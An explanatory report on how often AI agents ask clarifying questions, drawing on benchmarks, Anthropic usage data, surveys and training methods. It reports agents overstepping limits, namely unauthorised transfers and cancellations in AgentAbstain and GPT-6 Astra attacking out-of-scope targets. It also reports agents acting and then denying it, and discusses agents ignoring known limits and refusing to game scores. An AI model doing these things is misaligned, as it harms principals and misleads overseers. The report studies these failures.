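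Models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28% when two sources of information conflicted. They were no more likely to hold back on tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, than on tasks that only asked for a report. When a problem emerged partway through a task, the agent had already read the warning sign in 74% of the failures.

Some agents acted when they should have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred 500 dollars without authorisation after noting that the tool for verifying the transfer was missing. Three models tried to send 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 115 attempts, 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that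 it hadn't.

*AgentAbstain* counts either a refusal or a clarifying question as holding back, which is a major drawback for a principal. An agent that refuses whenever a detail is unclear could therefore get a perfect score without ever asking.

### Which error is more common

Most of these results suggest that agents ask too rarely. Every model in the original HiL-Bench study missed more than a third of the gaps, and all but one of the models in *AgentAbstain* were better at acting than at holding back. *AgentAbstain* also cites an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up missing details instead of asking. But a test in which every task has gaps is bound to find more under-asking than over-asking, because the agent should ask at least once in every task.

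Over-asking shows up when a test also includes complete requests or details that don't matter. GPT-5.2 over-asked in LHAW, and so did the agent that Suri and colleagues tested on ClarifyBench. Over-asking and under-asking can also occur together, as they did in PersonaCUABench.

Results vary too much within a family of models to label the whole family as asking too rarely or too often. GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model in LHAW, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro asked the fewest questions in HiL-Bench. Results for the same model also vary between studies. On office tasks in a simulated company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts in LHAW but in only 23% of sessions in the PricewaterhouseCoopers study of when answers are most useful. The two studies used different prompts and selections of tasks.

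Among models tested up to mid-2026, asking too rarely was probably a more common error than asking too often, especially in programming. There is too little evidence to say which error is more common among the newest models. Their higher HiL-Bench scores mean that they miss fewer gaps, but a model could do that by asking about nearly everything.

### What the tests leave out

The simulated person in these tests almost always knows the answer, replies immediately, and never tires of questions. An agent that takes every reply at face value would do well in HiL-Bench, but it would do badly with an office manager who misremembers which chair she wanted.

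The simulated person in HiL-Bench is also stricter than a real one. It replies "irrelevant question" to any question about something the annotators hadn't listed as a gap, even if a colleague would find it sensible. A question that covers several gaps gets credit for one at most. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but an agent that learned from them would send the office manager three separate messages when she might prefer one.

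Precision also depends on what share of the points in a test are gaps, where something important is missing. Suppose an agent asks at 80% of the gaps and at 10% of the other points. If half of the points are gaps, the agent's precision is 89% and its F1 is 84%. If one point in 20 is a gap, which may be closer to everyday errands, its precision falls to 30% and its F1 to 43%. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second the office manager would find most of its questions pointless.

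This research rarely covers purchases and contracts. HiL-Bench covers only software and databases, where a wrong guess makes the agent fail a test. *AgentAbstain* includes bookings and transfers, and Liu's negotiation benchmark requires approval for some deals, but none of these tests checks whether an agent asks more readily about a final sale than about an order with free returns.

Much of the evidence comes from one company, Scale AI, which produced HiL-Bench, HiL-Dynamics and LHAW. The company benefits commercially if developers decide their agents need more training. It has published the HiL-Bench code and most of the tasks, so other researchers can at least check the results.

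### Testing one's own agent

A company that wants to know how its own agent behaves can run a small version of these tests:

1. Collect about 50 past tasks where it's clear what the principal wanted, and check that the agent can complete them with full instructions.
2. Make a second version of each task without one important detail. In half of them, replace the detail with vague words such as "the usual chairs".
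3. Make a third version without a detail that the principal doesn't care about, such as the parcel service.
4. Check whether the agent could find the missing details in its files. If it could, a question about them is needless.
5. Write the principal's answers in advance, and include some that are wrong, late or simply "I don't know".
6. Run every version several times with the model, harness and prompt that the company actually uses, but with a shop account that can't pay.
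7. Count the missed gaps and the needless questions, and separately count any commitments that the agent made before asking.
8. Convert the counts into money, using the mix of tasks the agent will really face.
9. Repeat the test whenever the model, harness or prompt changes.

The eighth step can change which agent looks best. Suppose agent X misses 5 of 50 gaps and asks a needless question in 40 of the 50 complete tasks, while agent Y misses 15 gaps and asks 5 needless questions. In real use, one chair order in ten has a gap. Over 100 orders, X would ask 81 questions and make one mistake, while Y would ask 16 questions and make three mistakes.

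At 10 euros per question, X costs the office manager 810 euros plus the cost of one mistake, and Y costs her 160 euros plus the cost of three. Y is therefore cheaper if a mistake costs less than 325 euros, as it does when returns are free or, narrowly, when the restocking fee is 300 euros. For final sales, X is far cheaper, at 4,810 euros compared with 12,160.

These costs are rough, because a test with 50 gaps is small. X's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

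## What deployed agents and their users do

In most tests, a language model with no other work answers the agent's questions. Records of everyday use show how often agents consult real people. They are less useful for judging whether a question was needed, because nobody marked the gaps in the instructions in advance.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers whole sessions with Claude Code, and the figures on questions come from 500,000 of those sessions. The second covers about a million single actions by agents that other companies built on Claude. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude judge how complex each goal was, why the work stopped and how risky each action was. They compared its judgments with internal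 data where they could.

The study divides sessions into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones. The table lists the most common reasons Claude asked and users interrupted, across goals of all kinds.

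| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain something technical | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
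| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped, it asked the user to choose an approach or explain the request about half the time, and asked for confirmation only 11% of the time. In another third of its stops, it needed information or access, which even a perfectly confident agent might have had to request.

Some of the interruptions probably point to questions that Claude should have asked. If the 32% share also holds for the most complex goals, users supplied context or corrections in about 2.3% of turns on those goals. This figure isn't a count of missed questions, because some corrections concern ordinary mistakes and users can't correct a wrong guess they haven't noticed.

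### Many questions, but perhaps the wrong ones

An agent's question rate doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Suppose two agents each work through 100 turns, something important is missing in 16 of them, and each agent asks 16 questions. If one asks exactly where something is missing and the other asks at random, the first catches all 16 gaps and the second catches only two or three.

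Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also says that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may affect its figures.

Claude asked more questions on harder goals, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Turn length could also explain the increase, because complex turns probably contain more steps, and an agent that asked at random once every hundred steps would ask more often in longer turns. But users also had more time to interrupt in those turns, and their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions, which counts somewhat against turn length as the explanation.

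A high question rate is also compatible with the tests that found under-asking, because an agent can ask many questions and still guess where it should have asked. Suppose Claude's questions in real sessions were only as well targeted as those of Claude Opus 4.6 on HiL-Bench's software tasks, where 28% of questions were about a gap and the model found 36% of the gaps. In 100 turns on complex goals, Claude would ask about 16 questions, fewer than five of them about a real gap, and would miss another eight gaps.

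Real sessions may well go better than that. HiL-Bench used gaps that an agent couldn't fill by itself, while a developer's existing code often settles what the request left open. The developer may also be watching and add a detail before Claude needs it. To measure how well agents choose their questions in real use, a company would have to sample sessions from consenting users and have people judge where the agent should have asked.

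### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, which suggests they were still paying attention.

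Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent act without approval, interrupting is her main way to correct it. The office manager would be making much the same change if she stopped approving each shop the agent looked at and interrupted only when it started comparing bar stools.

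The switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose each kind of session, automatic or manual, had a fixed interruption rate, and sessions of both kinds had the same number of turns. For the switch to raise the average from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in manual ones. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also do harder work or have become quicker to spot trouble. Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

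The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Someone who tried the agent, disliked its mistakes and left would appear only among the beginners.

In more than 90% of turns, even the experienced users didn't intervene, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The records can't show how many of those turns they were watching. People often approve dangerous commands after many prompts, so a user who has stopped reading requests won't necessarily watch the agent's work any more closely.

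For agents that other companies built on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. Requiring confirmation before each one would produce about one request per 125 actions, few enough that a person could probably review them carefully. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. An agent that buys things would presumably take irreversible actions more often.

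### One person and several agents

Agents' questions become harder to handle when one person runs several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week in June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had at least five running at once at some point.

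OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and know the tools well, so their habits may not spread to other offices. But users elsewhere are handing over larger tasks as well. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with individual accounts sent Codex at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. (A language model estimated these times from the requests.)

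The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users therefore tend to hand over the largest task first, when a misunderstood goal wastes the most effort. An agent that saves its questions for later will often ask them after the largest task is done.

Users can also answer some questions in advance. Codex lets them save instructions for repeated work as "skills", and the share of weekly users who used at least one rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. Some skills came with the product, and others contained a team's own standards and procedures. An office manager could write down once that she never accepts final sales, so that agents would not have to ask her again.

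An internal Anthropic study that appeared in October 2026 describes what happens when the questions pile up. Nathan Wilmers and three co-authors based it on company data and 17 interviews, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. One engineer spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

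The 80% includes waiting for the next instruction after work is finished, as well as waiting for an answer to a question. It still suggests that many agents have time to keep searching while a question is pending.

Employees at Anthropic have started to build their own tools for this. Wang and colleagues say the tools sort competing requests, and Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026) adds that they reduce the need to check every piece of work individually. Anthropic makes and sells the agents it studied, and few companies use them as heavily, so the problem may be milder in other workplaces.

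Another response is to make agents ask less when people are busy. Wang and colleagues say that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short. This follows from the threshold formula. If a question costs a short-staffed office 30 euros instead of 10, the threshold for an order with a 300-euro restocking fee drops from 96.7% to 90%. The agent will then make more mistakes on busy days, but those risks are worth taking if someone has time to handle the returns.

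### What people say they want

Consumers seem more willing to delegate when they keep some control. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports on an Okta survey in which only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and minor decisions. For most uses, more than half of respondents were willing to delegate if they could approve or undo an action.

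Okta sells software that manages sign-ins and permissions, so it benefits if companies believe customers want more control over agents. The finding is still plausible, but it combines approving an order in advance with being able to undo it later. Approval takes the principal's time before every order, while undoing takes her time only when something has gone wrong.

A survey by Ping Identity, which like Okta sells identity software, seems to contradict Okta's. According to Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents*, only 5% of consumers were comfortable with AI acting with their approval, and 3% with routine transactions without final approval. Another 56% were comfortable with low-stakes support and 29% with recommendations. The four figures total 93%, so people apparently had to pick one level of autonomy. If so, the 5% figure counts those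 who chose that level over the others, not everyone who would accept an agent that asks first.

In the same survey, 42% would let an agent spend at most $100 and 22% would allow no financial transactions. That leaves up to 36% who might let it spend more, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% who were comfortable with agents acting at all. A company deciding how often its agent should ask would learn more from its customers' behavior than from either survey.

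Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome and more on demanding tasks. An agent that asks more often just because a task is hard may therefore annoy the people who most wanted to delegate it.

### Missing a limit and crossing one

Some agents go beyond their authority without asking. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

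That same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The results show that a more capable agent isn't automatically better at respecting limits, though security tests don't measure how often an agent would overspend on chairs.

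An agent can exceed its authority in two ways, and a better policy for asking mainly helps with one of them. Suppose the office manager's first message rules out final sales. One agent has forgotten this by checkout and orders 40 chairs that she can't return. Another agent notes the restriction in its log, decides that the chairs are too good to miss, and orders them anyway.

The first agent needs something that makes it stop and check, such as a rule that it must ask before any final sale. The second agent already knows what the office manager would say, so asking her would tell it nothing new, and her answer would only get in its way. Teaching it to recognise its own uncertainty won't help, since it isn't uncertain. She needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as a shop account that can't pay or a program that refuses the order.

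A third agent, between these two, notices a limit but wrongly concludes that it doesn't apply. It might reason that the sale isn't really final because the seller sometimes takes chairs back as a favour. A question does help here, because the agent has misjudged what she meant. But it will ask only if it recognises that its interpretation is open to doubt, or if a fixed rule makes it ask.

A violation rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the accounts of the Davos deal don't establish which one it was. A developer could repeat the limit beside the final order button and run the same tasks again. If most of the violations disappear, the agent had probably overlooked the limit or lost track of it. If they continue, the agent is misreading the limit or ignoring it. Its log may show which, but not conclusively, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its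 decision.

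## Training agents to ask better

Better training could help agents notice gaps in their instructions. But developers train and compare models largely on tests that count completed work, and an agent can score higher on those tests by guessing instead of asking.

### Why a lucky guess pays

Suppose a grader gives an agent one point for ordering the right chairs and nothing for any other result. An agent that is 80% sure that chair model A is right earns 0.8 points on average by ordering it. If it asks "A or B?" and the test ends there, it earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average even when the agent is only 1% sure.

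Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, giving no credit for "I don't know". They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests produces models that bluff. Their analysis covers factual errors and, as they state, excludes ambiguous requests, so it applies to the chair order only by analogy. They do, however, list requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit.

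"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the test's instructions as a remedy. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 90%, the penalty is nine points, so an agent that is 80% confident would lose one point on average by guessing and should abstain. For t at 75%, the formula gives a penalty of three points, not the two printed in the paper. The target t is equivalent to the escalation threshold 1 − c/w, because compared with a right answer, abstaining loses c = 1 point and a mistake loses w = 1/(1 − t) points.

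Stating the penalty may not be enough, since the models in the exam experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues were given the penalties and still answered almost every question. Kalai and colleagues want the targets included in the main benchmarks, which developers already try to do well on.

Asking can raise an agent's score even without penalties if the test includes a user who replies. An agent that asks "A or B?" then earns a full point instead of 0.8. However, a model trained this way may still rarely ask.

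### Paying for the question as well as the answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5, a small open model, to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about a company's tax losses that didn't give the year. At each turn the model could think, ask or answer, and GPT-4o played a user who knew what the question meant. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three rewards:

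- The answer reward runs from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the final answer matches the right one.
- The information reward compares how likely the right answer looks with and without the user's reply. An unchanging copy of the model supplies both probabilities, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between their logarithms, within limits.
- The bonus is +0.30 for asking about an ambiguous question and −0.30 for failing to. On a clear question, asking loses 0.30 and not asking earns nothing.

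Suppose the office manager asks what the chairs cost, and the records show one order in 2024 and another in 2025. Once she says she means the 2025 order, the probability of the right price rises from 40% to 80%, which earns a reward of 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21.

| What the agent does | Answer | Information | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which year?" and answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
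| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Asks "Could you say more?", learns nothing and guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

(During training, the program scales the information reward separately, so the totals only show which behaviour the rewards favour.)

Li and colleagues removed the rewards in turn and tested the results on 1,952 questions:

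| Rewards used | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the information reward makes its questions more useful. Simpler methods did worse. Given a prompt that let it either ask or answer, the untrained model asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, and scored 0.481. A version trained only to imitate sample conversations never asked and scored 0.581.

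The trained model still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so for every 100 questions it would ask for clarification on about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't. With the same training, Google's Gemma 2 would ask on about 13 that needed it and 3 that didn't, with a slightly lower answer score of 0.774. Li and colleagues report one training run per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

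### Asking in the middle of a task

Financial questions have one right answer, but an agent that uses tools pursues a goal over many steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* therefore trains a separate small model to monitor the agent. After each tool call, this model either asks the user a question or stays silent.

The method rewards a question by how much it and the reply change the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and useless questions often earn less because the irrelevant text makes the model's probability estimate less accurate. The method therefore needs no labels marking which requests are ambiguous, but it does need each user's true goal.

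The researchers trained the small model on 500 simulated retail tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, or about two more tasks in each set. This agent had little to gain, since it averaged only 18% when it knew the user's full intent from the start. Before training, the small model didn't help and asked 4.2 questions per task, compared with 1.3 afterwards.

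With a trained question-asker, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.0%, calculated from the results for each agent (the paper reports an average of 27.3%). For DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger untrained question-asker did just as well, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

The two methods use different scorers for the questions. In the information-gain method, the model under training scores its own questions. When Li and colleagues tried this with CIGAsk, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous questions. They attribute this to a scoring standard that shifts as the model changes, but the reward in the information-gain study rose steadily without a fixed scorer.

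### Which facts matter, and who knows them

A question can be relevant and still get no useful answer. The office manager can say whether the new chairs will stand on carpet, but probably not how hard their castors should be. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both whether questions are relevant and whether the person asked can answer them, using software fault reports from which they had removed information.

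A coding agent given 700 incomplete reports fixed 23.7% of the faults, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over different combinations of the others. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, scored highest at 0.183, followed by how to implement the fix (0.098) and what the program should do instead (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

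Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that the information people most often leave out isn't the most valuable. But their text and table are inconsistent about which kind of information is missing from 65% of reports. If the table is right, people most often leave out error details, which are also the most valuable information to have.

To find out which questions users can answer, the researchers checked whether the full report contained each answer. Users could typically answer questions about things they could see or do, such as a version number or the output of a command, but they could rarely describe the program's internal workings.

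They used both findings to train an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions. Its reward averages four scores: whether the questions avoid repeating what the report says, whether they fit this particular report, whether the user can answer them, and how valuable the information is. If a set of questions fails one check, it scores zero on the later ones.

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per task |
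|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Trained model without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained model without the value score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model with all four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

GPT-5 and the fully trained model differ by only three faults out of 250, so the trained model's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Removing the answerability score erased nearly all the benefit. Even with the score, only about 37% of the model's questions had an answer in the full report.

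### Prompts, detectors and training compared

Instead of retraining the models, a developer can give one of them the job of noticing when a task lacks information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separates this job from writing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combined system completed 69.4% of underspecified coding tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and it reserved its questions for the harder tasks.

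A separate detector can still miss gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that plain prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method both often missed necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. With up to five questions per task, that method had the highest F1 score with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The approaches differ in what a developer has to supply and in how far the results carry over:

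| Approach | What it requires | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few lines of text | Depends heavily on the model and product |
| Separate detector (*Ask or Assume?*) | Extra model calls on every task | Coding |
| Information gain | 500 training tasks with known goals, and a small model running beside the agent | Retail, then airline tasks without retraining, with five agents |
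| *Asking What Matters* | 700 trial runs, 4,000 training examples, and a medium-sized model beside the agent | Software projects it hadn't trained on |
| CIGAsk | Thousands of questions labelled ambiguous or clear, and about 22 hours on eight high-end chips | Three kinds of question, after retraining for each |

Without retraining, CIGAsk responded with a question to 5.6% of the items in one general-knowledge collection and 9.4% in another. When it had to answer directly, it did about as well as before. This shows that it didn't start asking about everything, but not that the questions it asked were useful.

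A company with a few dozen records of past purchases is probably better off starting with a detector. Training makes more sense for a company with thousands of orders and known outcomes, because a small trained model can replace a large one that asks more questions.

### What the rewards leave out

A model can earn rewards with generic questions such as "Could you provide more details?" if the simulated user responds by explaining everything. The information-gain study prevented this with a simulated user who reveals a detail only when the model asks for it specifically. Vijayvargiya and colleagues penalised questions that resembled those the model asked about other reports. Rewarding questions that another model judged to be good didn't work. Success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without any questions.

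The simulated users in training, like those in tests, never tire of questions. CIGAsk also depends on their replies being correct. When a weaker model played the user, it answered correctly in only one of the eight cases that Li and colleagues checked, and the agent trained with it asked for clarification on only 46.2% of the ambiguous questions. An agent trained on unreliable replies could therefore ask too few questions of a principal who knows exactly what she wants.

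SWE-INTERACT, a test from Scale Labs, uses a tougher simulated user modelled on real coding sessions. This user starts vague, reveals requirements gradually and adds new ones after seeing the work. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when they got all the instructions at once, but only 25% when they had to work with this user.

None of the three training methods accounts for what a mistake would cost a particular principal. In CIGAsk, let p be the chance that a question is ambiguous. Counting only the bonus, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better when

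0.9p > 0.3, or p > 1/3.

The other rewards lower this figure, but it doesn't depend on whether the chairs can be returned or how busy the principal is. Suppose an agent is 85% sure that an order is right, and a wrong order incurs a 300-euro restocking fee, so ordering without asking loses 45 euros on average. The agent should ask an office manager whose time costs 10 euros but not a director whose time costs 60, whereas an agent with one trained habit would treat them the same way.

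A developer can instead train the agent to respond to a stated cost. SGP, a method by Berant and colleagues (2025) that Li and colleagues use for comparison, includes a cost coefficient that adjusts how readily the model asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a model on different cost ratios and showed that even a small model can learn the arithmetic. The HiL-Bench training run, by contrast, applied the same penalty to every needless question.

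### Learning one principal's preferences

An agent can also learn from the answers its principal gives. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests whether coding assistants can use what a person told them in earlier sessions to ask fewer questions in later ones.

An agent can stop asking sooner when less is at stake. Suppose it starts by treating every rate at which the office manager might choose A over B as equally likely, and she then chooses A n times in a row. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that she wants A next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With free returns, the agent reaches its threshold of 66.7% after one answer. It needs 28 answers with the restocking fee and 398 for a final sale.

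These numbers hold only if her taste never changes. If there is a 5% chance before each order that she has switched to B, the agent can't be more than 95% sure, however long her record is, so it should keep asking about every order with a restocking fee. The simulated user in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* isn't allowed to contradict or withdraw anything it said earlier in a conversation, so it is easier to learn from than a person who changes her mind. A reader commenting on the paper asked for a way to make an assistant forget, so that it doesn't apply last month's preferences to this week's problems.

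An approval is riskier to learn from than an answer. Suppose the office manager approves a final-sale order of chairs because new staff start on Monday and no other seller can deliver in time. If the agent records only her approval, it may conclude that she accepts final sales and order the next 40 chairs without asking. But her approval covered only that order, and if she gave it without reading, it isn't good evidence of what she wanted.

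The agent should store its principal's reason and the date with each answer, and use them to decide what to propose. It can list model A first in its next request because she has chosen it before. But it should skip the request only if she has given explicit permission, such as "reorder model A without asking until December, if we can return it".
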